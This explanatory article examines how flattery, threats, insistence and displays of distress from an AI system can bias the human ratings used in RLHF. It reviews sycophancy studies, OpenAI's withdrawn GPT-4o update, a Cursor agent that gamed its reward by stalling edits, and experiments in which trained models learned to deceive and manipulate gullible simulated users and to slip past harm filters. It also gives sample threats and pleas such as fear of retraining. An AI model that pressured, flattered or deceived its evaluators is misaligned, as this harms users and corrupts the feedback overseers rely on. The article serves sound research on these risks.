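# Discounting human feedback obtained under pressure from the AI being trained

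## What feedback is at issue, and how does it train an AI system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots and coding assistants, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare, score or approve answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce whatever they judged favorably. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the method as an important tool for putting the latest machine learning systems to use.

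Training on human feedback relies on the person's judgment reflecting the quality of the work. But a system that talks with the person judging it can also influence that person by threatening, nagging, flattering or pleading. Pressured feedback is a rating or approval that such conduct helped produce, apart from the merits of the work. Discounting it means giving it less weight as evidence, or none. Nobody appears to have published a training pipeline that does this from end to end. Related fields include the law on consent given under duress or undue influence, experiments on coerced confessions, and studies of how AI systems affect the people who rate them. Applying a lesson from any of these fields to AI training is an inference that needs its own defence.

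### Who gives the feedback, and who can be pressed

An evaluator here is anyone whose judgment trains or authorises an AI system. Some evaluators give ratings, which are judgments of quality such as a score, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Others give approvals, which are yes-or-no decisions on whether a system's work or action can go ahead.

Paid raters mostly compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the interface that the AI company Anthropic used for its early work, as Lambert describes it, the rater holds a conversation with the model and chooses between two possible replies. Where raters choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose, so the model can try to influence them over many turns. Other raters compare answers to prompts that somebody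 else wrote. They see only two answers from the model, which could include a flattering or pleading sentence but can't build up pressure over a conversation. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the answers, since separating the two jobs might avoid sycophancy (agreeing with or praising a user when the facts call for correction). However, separating them makes multi-turn data impractical to collect, because a live conversation cannot wait for a second person.

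Ordinary users give feedback too, by clicking thumbs up or down or choosing between two replies shown side by side. They have usually been talking with the system already, often about something that matters to them. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, but it can hardly pressure anyone because it only suggests the next edit. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, has more opportunity to pressure users, because they give it instructions and read its replies. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to the agent into reward signals and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours. The reported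 measures include whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Both depend on the user's willingness to complain as well as on the quality of the code.

### How much human judgment still counts in 2026

AI training relies less on human feedback than it once did, though nobody outside the companies can say how much less. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which was trained first on human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning against a model of human comparisons. By 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards had become central. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, so there is no person for the AI to flatter. For open-ended work, developers increasingly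 write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model scores one by one. The drawback, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, is that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the AI judge.

Price explains much of the shift from human to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one by an AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert also describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise but biased, and reports that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

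Pressured feedback is therefore a problem for part of the training signal. It probably matters most where no automatic check exists, as with advice, tone, or whether a finished job is what the customer wanted. Approvals raise a separate concern because they authorise real actions, such as deleting a database, whether or not they are ever used in training.

### From a comparison to a changed system

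In the first stage of training on comparisons, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer stores each prompt with the winning and the losing answer. Some interfaces also collect notes or a degree of preference, but in its early work Anthropic reduced even its eight-point scale to a binary preference before training.

Second, the developer trains a reward model on these records. This is a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward r. The most common sort, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

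P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible, usually by minimising −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the pairs.

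Third, the developer trains the system itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the system writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Most pipelines combine several signals, and their relative weights affect the result.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one ends with a plea for a high score, and evaluators choose that one 60 times in 100. The rewards that fit this record differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the reward model attributes this difference to the plea, it will score every later answer containing the plea about 0.4 higher. An answer with the plea that is 0.3 worse on its merits will then outscore a better answer without it. The record shows which answer the evaluators chose each time but not their reasons.

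### Why the incentive needs no intention

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as incentivised if it increases the reward that the system receives during training, regardless of what the system wants. The paper builds on causal influence diagrams, which chart how a system's actions lead to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. An evaluator's judgment is on such a path by design. A system can raise its score by improving the evaluator's opinion of its work or by pleading for the evaluator's pity, and the training update does not distinguish between the two because it uses only the score.

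Carroll and colleagues stress that a system with an incentive to influence people may never act on it, because of limited data, too little training or low capability. They also stress that the incentive is weaker where the system has little power to affect people. Longer optimisation horizons give the system more opportunity to influence people, since some kinds of influence take many steps.

If the developer collects comparisons first and then freezes the reward model, the reward during reinforcement learning comes from a fixed prediction of evaluators' reactions, not from the evaluators themselves. That prediction will favor pleading only if pleading won earlier comparisons or resembles something that did. When live users supply the reward, as at Cursor, each round of training can reinforce whatever behavior got favorable reactions from them that day.

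Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer depended on the edits it made. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not count against it. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fell steeply when this was left unchecked. The team caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. A clarifying question is hardly pressure, but the episode shows that an unintended quirk in a reward function can change how an agent deals with the person judging it.

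Jackson and colleagues also make a case for optimism. Real users are trying to get something done and are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt to cheat amounts to a bug report. That seems right for tricks that leave the user with broken code. It is less convincing for tricks that leave the user pleased. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had, among other changes, an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic and the company withdrew it within days, although trials with a small share of users had looked good. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (How far flattery itself raises ratings is a question for experiments.)

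### Pressure, persuasion and deception

An evaluator can change her mind without being pressured. Suppose she rejects a function, and the coding agent points out that it passes every test and that her objection rests on a misread line. If she then approves it, the agent has persuaded her honestly, and her approval is better evidence than her first refusal was. A pipeline that discounted the approval would lose valuable data.

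Carroll and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since a persuaded person generally knows that someone is trying to change her mind. Covertness can't identify pressure, because a threat has to be open to work. A more useful criterion, which follows from the definition of pressured feedback, is whether what moved the evaluator bears on the merits of the work. A test result meets this criterion, but the system's announced unhappiness at a low score does not. Some cases are borderline. "If you reject this patch, the server will fail at midnight" is a reason if the fault already exists, and a threat if the agent would cause the failure. Repeating a sound argument for the tenth time doesn't strengthen it and only makes it harder for the evaluator to hold out.

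Deception about the work, by contrast, gives the evaluator false information about its merits but leaves her free to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general user preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

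Evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% on questions with the general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programs. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote convoluted code that passed the few tests evaluators ran.

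Those numbers now need a large caveat, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the story that the questions were about. The system being trained saw so little of it that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Answering correctly was therefore close to impossible, and the system could earn reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training in the general reward-model setting raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific setting or the programming experiment, though they found that prompts were cut off in the programming experiment too. Wen's group told them that the limited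 information was part of the design.

The human errors that Wen and colleagues measured were real, but they came from models trained in a setting where honest answers had little chance of being rewarded, so the size of the effect should not be generalized to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the underlying incentive. They say it has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators.

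*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later reported a result similar to Wen's, using a different method. The experiment put a small model in the role of a shopping assistant and controlled what it knew about a product. After RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted in 84.5% of cases where it had no information, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where it had been told the product lacked the feature, up from 11.8%. Its internal estimates of the truth had not worsened to the same degree. The study counted the model's false claims, as classified by another AI model, and did not measure how many people they would have fooled.

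Deception and pressure call for different remedies. More time, better tests and access to the source text help an evaluator whom a system is deceiving. They help much less when the evaluator already knows the work is poor and approves it to make the messages stop.

### Four routes to a pressured approval

Pressure on an evaluator can take at least four forms. The law has its own, narrower definitions of some of them.

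- **Threat:** the system indicates that it will cause harm, or withhold something the evaluator needs, unless the judgment goes its way. *"Approve this change or I will send your manager the messages I found."*
- **Insistence:** the system repeats its request, with no new reasons, until refusing becomes more tiresome than agreeing. *"I am asking for the sixth time: please mark this as complete."*
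- **Flattery:** the system praises the evaluator in a way that makes a favourable judgment more likely. *"Someone with your eye for design will see at once why this version is right."*
- **Distress:** the system presents itself as suffering or about to be harmed, in a way that bears on the decision. *"A low score means they will retrain me, and I am frightened of that."*

A single message can combine these kinds of pressure. For example, a plea repeated often enough expresses both insistence and distress. The distress can be pressure even if it is real. Whether an AI system can suffer is an open question, but even a truthful report of suffering would not be evidence that the code works.

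## Does flattery raise the ratings an AI system receives?

Flattery usually raises the ratings an AI system receives, but only modestly, and in some settings it has no effect or lowers them. Researchers have studied flattery far more than threats or displays of distress, because chatbots flatter people every day and a short instruction can make one do it more.

Most of the studies measure agreement with the user, which is broader than praise and often appropriate. If a programmer correctly says that her loop runs one step too far, an assistant is right to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. Agreement is warranted when the user's claim is valid, a stated preference is genuine, or an experience deserves acknowledgment, and unwarranted when the situation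 calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A good rating for warranted agreement is sound evidence about the answer. The worrying ratings are those an answer earned by agreeing when it should have objected, and many studies can't show how many of their ratings were of that kind.

### An AI that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions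 of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 0.64 points higher in the reading experiment and 0.46 points higher in the live chat, or about 9% in both. Their trust in the AI's competence was 6 to 8% higher, their trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher, and they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

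The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, in which 801 people read the replies and half of them believed that a person had written them. Siding with participants raised quality ratings by 0.90 points, which widened the reported range of gains to between 9 and 15%. Participants rated replies with an AI label 0.64 points lower, but siding with them raised their belief that they were in the right by about as much with the label as without it. In the first experiment, rewriting some replies to sound like a close friend had no significant effect on quality ratings, so people were apparently rewarding the verdict in their favor.

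The 9% figure needs careful handling because it compares an AI that approves of the user with one that condemns the user. Few comparisons in training are that stark. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so an AI told to condemn everyone must have been unfair to some participants, who had good reason to rate it lower.

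*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. Both had the same instructions on tone and format. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it higher on emotional support (d = 0.54, or about half a standard deviation), support for their self-esteem (d = 0.73) and giving them certainty (d = 0.39) than those who used the neutral AI rated theirs. The difference in informational support, which covers practical advice and new perspectives, was close to zero (d = 0.07) and not significant.

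Flattery seems to raise ratings on some questions much more than on others. Questions about the information in an answer may be fairly safe, but asking whether it was "helpful", a common word in rating instructions, is riskier. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by the same group, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful than those who talked to the neutral one did, and the difference persisted across sessions.

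Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. Both groups described their own experience accurately, but a pipeline that stored only their choices would treat a preference for easy conversation as a judgment about the quality of the advice.

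### When the ordinary model already flatters

None of this shows how an ordinary chatbot would have scored. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included one as a baseline, using GPT-5.4-mini without instructions to play a character. The other three versions used the same model with instructions that made it objective (putting accuracy ahead of agreement), softly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic.

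Automated tests confirmed that the characters behaved differently. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version still ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft sycophant 44.7% and the strong sycophant 8.7%. On questions without this pressure, all four scored between 53 and 55%, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way but left its general knowledge about the same.

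Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the four versions. The objective version averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale for satisfaction, against the baseline's 4.41, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26. It also scored 0.78 points below the baseline for respect after statistical adjustment. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

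A likely explanation is that the baseline already received most of the approval that agreement can win. Without any encouragement, it agreed with users' stated views on 72 to 80% of test questions, where 50% would be neutral. It validated users in 78% of its replies to questions about their personal and social lives, compared with 50% for the objective version. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, slightly more often than the strong sycophant's did. A developer who tested a more flattering variant against this baseline would find no gain and might conclude that flattery does not matter, when in fact its effect appears as lower ratings for a more candid model.

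With about 50 people for each version, the study could easily have missed a gain of less than a quarter of a point. The instructions also changed both the model's manner and its willingness to agree, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell which of the two changes people disliked. Their second study suggests that the approval was a poor guide to usefulness. 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and an AI grader found no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails.

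Very heavy praise can lower people's opinion of an AI system. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) prepared AI replies to workplace and personal conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic", which glorified the user's point of view. They collected 502 valid questionnaires on the work conflicts and 501 on the personal ones. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell as the praise grew heavier, most clearly in the work conflicts. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except in conflicts about personal relationships, where it rose again for the hyper-sycophantic replies.

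These results are compatible with Cheng's. An AI that condemns the user would be at the bottom of Yu and Rau's scale, so a sycophantic reply could easily beat it and still lose to a mildly supportive one. Yu and Rau's participants were also judging replies to conflicts in a questionnaire, and people may notice flattery sooner when they have no stake in the conflict. If the curve holds in training, optimizing for such ratings would tend to produce as much flattery as people accept without minding, rather than ever more gushing praise. Flattery at that level is harder to spot in the data.

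### What evaluators chose in three preference datasets

Experiments of this kind show what flattery can do when researchers turn it up on purpose. Training data contains whatever mixture of answers the models happened to write. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore examined three public collections of human comparisons. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each, kept those in which the user had made some claim, and had an AI grader place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader also judged whether each claim was valid. Their main measure is a margin:

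margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

The margin was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties are the most common outcome in all three, and they pull the margin toward zero. Anyone building a pipeline also needs the result for pairs in which the two answers differ, so the last three rows of the table calculate it from the study's percentages with ties excluded.

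| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | Users of an open website, comparing models | Annotators in five countries |
| Margin for the more agreeable answer | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Pairs tied on agreeableness | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Where the answers differed: evaluators preferred the more agreeable one | 59% | 59% | 52% |
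| Where only one answer agreed without warrant: evaluators preferred it | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Where only one answer objected without warrant: evaluators preferred it | 41% | 26% | 39% |

As the bottom row shows, evaluators disliked answers that wrongly contradicted the user, and in Chatbot Arena that dislike was much stronger than their liking for unwarranted agreement. So part of the general preference for agreeable answers is a preference for correct ones. The margins for valid factual claims support this, at +14.5 in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena, well above the overall figures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

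There is still reason to worry that flattery raises ratings. The largest margin in favor of agreement reported for any type of claim, +23.4, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, which a good adviser should dispute. The same type of claim gave +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where evaluators also marked down agreement with unsupported claims that users made about themselves (−7.7).

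The datasets disagree partly because the judges were different people with different instructions. Chatbot Arena voters usually rate replies to their own messages and can choose whichever they like best. HH-RLHF crowdworkers play the part of the person asking. Community Alignment's organizers set out to study differences in values and presented four answers at a time, which may lead annotators to reflect more. The conversations also differ. HH-RLHF has more valid claims, while Chatbot Arena has more invalid ones and more users who have signaled that they don't want to hear disagreement. Community Alignment has more talk about morality and the self. The study can't separate these causes because no group of people judged the same answers under two sets of instructions.

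The effect also appears in Community Alignment, where the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1 among American annotators, though this figure comes from only 375 comparisons. An overall margin near zero can hide opposite tendencies that cancel out.

The user's attitude also made a difference. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 points for valid claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement and −3.5 for invalid claims from users who seemed open to it, so users who seemed open to correction tended to reward it. The stakes had no consistent effect. As they went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

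All these numbers depend on an AI grader. It matched the majority view of three human annotators on 275 of 299 test items, and in all 24 errors it flagged unwarranted agreement where the majority did not. Two other AI graders reproduced the direction of the result in every dataset, but the three graders often differed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable. Random grading errors would make a real preference look smaller than it is, so the true margins could be somewhat larger.

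What a model learns can also differ from what evaluators meant to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with high scores. A reward model has to judge from the text whether a claim was valid, and where it can't, favoring agreement with the user may predict the ratings well enough. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so how often this happens is unknown.

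Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Meta group also had a language model write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that it had selected as likely to favor sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model against each rubric, and against a second rubric that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the original rubrics gave unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposing ones. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that rubrics can introduce the bias, but not how often they do.

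### Thumbs-up clicks in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead someone to believe false things, hand moral judgments over to the AI, or let it make personal decisions or write messages that ought to express the person's own values. Flattery is only part of this category, but sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting a user's beliefs.

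Flagged conversations of all three types had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This evidence comes from large-scale real use and from the same signal that some companies train on. But it does not show that the troubling behavior caused the good ratings. Suppose a man asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him, Claude confirms it, and he clicks thumbs-up. To know how the confirmation affected his rating, one would need his rating of a skeptical reply to the same message, which he never saw. He might be a generous rater, or grateful for an hour of attention. His rating also applied to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply pleased him. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They did find the same pattern within every subject area, so the result isn't due only to people rating conversations about relationships more kindly than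 conversations about code.

The ratings looked different in the much rarer conversations where harm seemed to have happened already. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, but users who had acted against their own values, or taken on moral judgments that were not really theirs, gave far fewer. This is probably because the classifier recognized the last two harms partly by signs of regret, such as users sending a message that Claude drafted and then coming back to say "it wasn't me". Unlike users who regret a message, those who have come to believe in a conspiracy feel well informed and don't know that anything went wrong. The low ratings therefore partly reflect how the researchers identified the cases. They still suggest that users will report a harm once they notice it, which may be long after a pipeline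 has counted their earlier approval.

Raw clicks do not feed directly into a trained model, either. Sharma and colleagues took a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and tested it on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 answers to each and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger groups of them. As the groups grew, the share of disempowering answers among its picks barely changed. The reward model did not strongly favor such answers, but it did little to prevent them.

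### OpenAI's withdrawn update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of reliance on user approval going wrong in a commercial product. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

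In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that besides complimenting users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Users' approval influenced the trial before release as well as the thumbs-based reward. In the trial, OpenAI looked at measures such as users' thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. If users favor agreeable answers, a model trained partly on their approval will do well in a test that measures approval, so the test can't reveal the problem. OpenAI's other automated tests also gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

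Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about a change in its tone, though nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over a few testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". It has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

No one can tell from this episode how strong the effect of thumbs data was, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. It also noted that thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen cases where it made sycophancy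 worse, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a user profile directly before a question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### How large an effect to expect

When paid evaluators compare two answers that differ in agreeableness, a reasonable starting guess is that they prefer the more agreeable one 50 to 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. That figure is an upper guess for the effect of flattery itself, because some of the agreement was warranted and the agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

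The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives a similar figure. Its reported margin of error implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a gap of 0.46 points means that a random rating of the sycophantic AI would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59 times in 100. The match is partly luck, since the comparisons are so different, but a typical effect many times larger would be surprising.

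Developers should expect flattery to raise ratings by more than this when the evaluator is also the user, is discussing her own conduct or relationships, and has made it clear that she doesn't want an argument. They should expect a smaller effect for factual questions from people who invite correction, and for annotators who have no stake in the conversation. Lavish praise of someone's work may well lower the rating. If the current model is already agreeable, more flattery may not raise ratings further, so the developer should look for the bias in low scores for candid answers.

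A small bias in each comparison can still matter, because training applies it repeatedly. In the Meta group's rubric experiment, the difference in unwarranted agreement between the two sets of models was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 3 points after 1,000, and it was still growing. None of these studies measured the most direct form of the problem, in which a system praises the evaluator at the moment of judgment to raise its score. Training could produce more effective flattery than anything the researchers wrote into their instructions.

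The effect varies between datasets, which is a strong reason for developers to measure it in their own data before attempting a statistical correction. Someone who applied the figure for moral disputes in Chatbot Arena to Community Alignment would be correcting for a bias that Community Alignment's annotators did not have, and would penalize answers for agreeing with people who were right.

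## Do AI systems use pressure or distress to win approval?

AI systems sometimes pressure the people who judge them, though few cases have been publicly documented. In simulated training, language models have learned to manipulate the users who rate them. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) tried to pressure real people into accepting their code, and both people refused. Machines that plead can also change what people do, but there is little evidence that pleading leads people to rate a machine's work more highly.

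### Training on simulated users

In most of the flattery experiments, researchers told a model how to behave and measured how people reacted. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead let a model learn through training what earned good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers selected the best- and worst-rated conversations, trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst, and had the updated model talk with the simulated users again. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

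Nobody asked the model to manipulate anyone, but the researchers deliberately chose four settings where they expected it to lose approval by behaving well.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge the user already felt | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Help with bookings | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool had failed | Lie about the booking, or talk the user out of making it |
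| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after the user took the risk | Leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations.

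In one of those conversations, a simulated transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The trained model suggested taking a little break. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful. The conversation was pleasant when it was rated, and any damage to the organ would have come long afterward.

The model mostly learned flattery, false reassurance and deception rather than threats or displays of distress, probably because of how the experiment was designed. Training could only reinforce behavior the model tried, and a safety-trained assistant rarely threatens anyone. The simulated users' prompts also led them to reward agreement and good news. Testing whether training can teach a model to threaten or plead would require simulated users who give in to threats and pleas.

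### How the models found the users they could manipulate

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they made most users sensible and left a small share "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation came with notes about the user's history and character, like those kept by a commercial chatbot's memory feature.

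Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently. In a pair of test conversations, the same chef wrote that he had shouted at his assistant and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the harm his anger was doing and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff were incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

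Some simple arithmetic shows why training would produce this split. Suppose a share p of users is gameable, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by g but lowers everyone else's by l. If the model gives harmful replies to everybody, then

change in average rating = p·g − (1 − p)·l

Suppose a share p of users are gameable, and a harmful reply raises the reward by g with each of them and lowers it by l with each other user. If the model gives harmful replies to everyone, the average reward changes by p·g − (1 − p)·l. With p = 0.02, this is positive only if g is more than 49 times l, so below that ratio the majority's good judgment protects everyone. If the model can tell the two groups apart and gives harmful replies only to gameable users, the change is p·g, which is positive however few of them there are, and the majority no longer protects them.

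In further tests where half the users were gameable, models could learn to tell users apart even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. They could use arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the opening message, or the user's second message, although in some of these cases they were a little less accurate.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer from manipulation tailored to them, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. Raters who talk live with the model before judging it lose some of that protection, since their messages reveal something about them.

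### Fixes that failed or made the behavior subtler

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, including comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer. The tests were a poor guide even without this effect, because many of the manipulative models scored about the same as the original, and the one trained with 2% gameable users had scores indistinguishable from the original's.

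The second fix used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter: one with a general instruction to look for harm, one with a written list of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best across the settings, and combining their advantages did not reliably help.

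In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. One simulated user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model trained with the filter didn't mention the failure. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a short film or a trailer first. A customer would discover a lie about a booking on arrival, but might never suspect this advice because it sounds considerate.

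The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It caught most of the bad conversations there, yet the model still learned to produce harmful replies, apparently by generalizing from borderline conversations that passed. (What this means for the design of filters is a separate question.)

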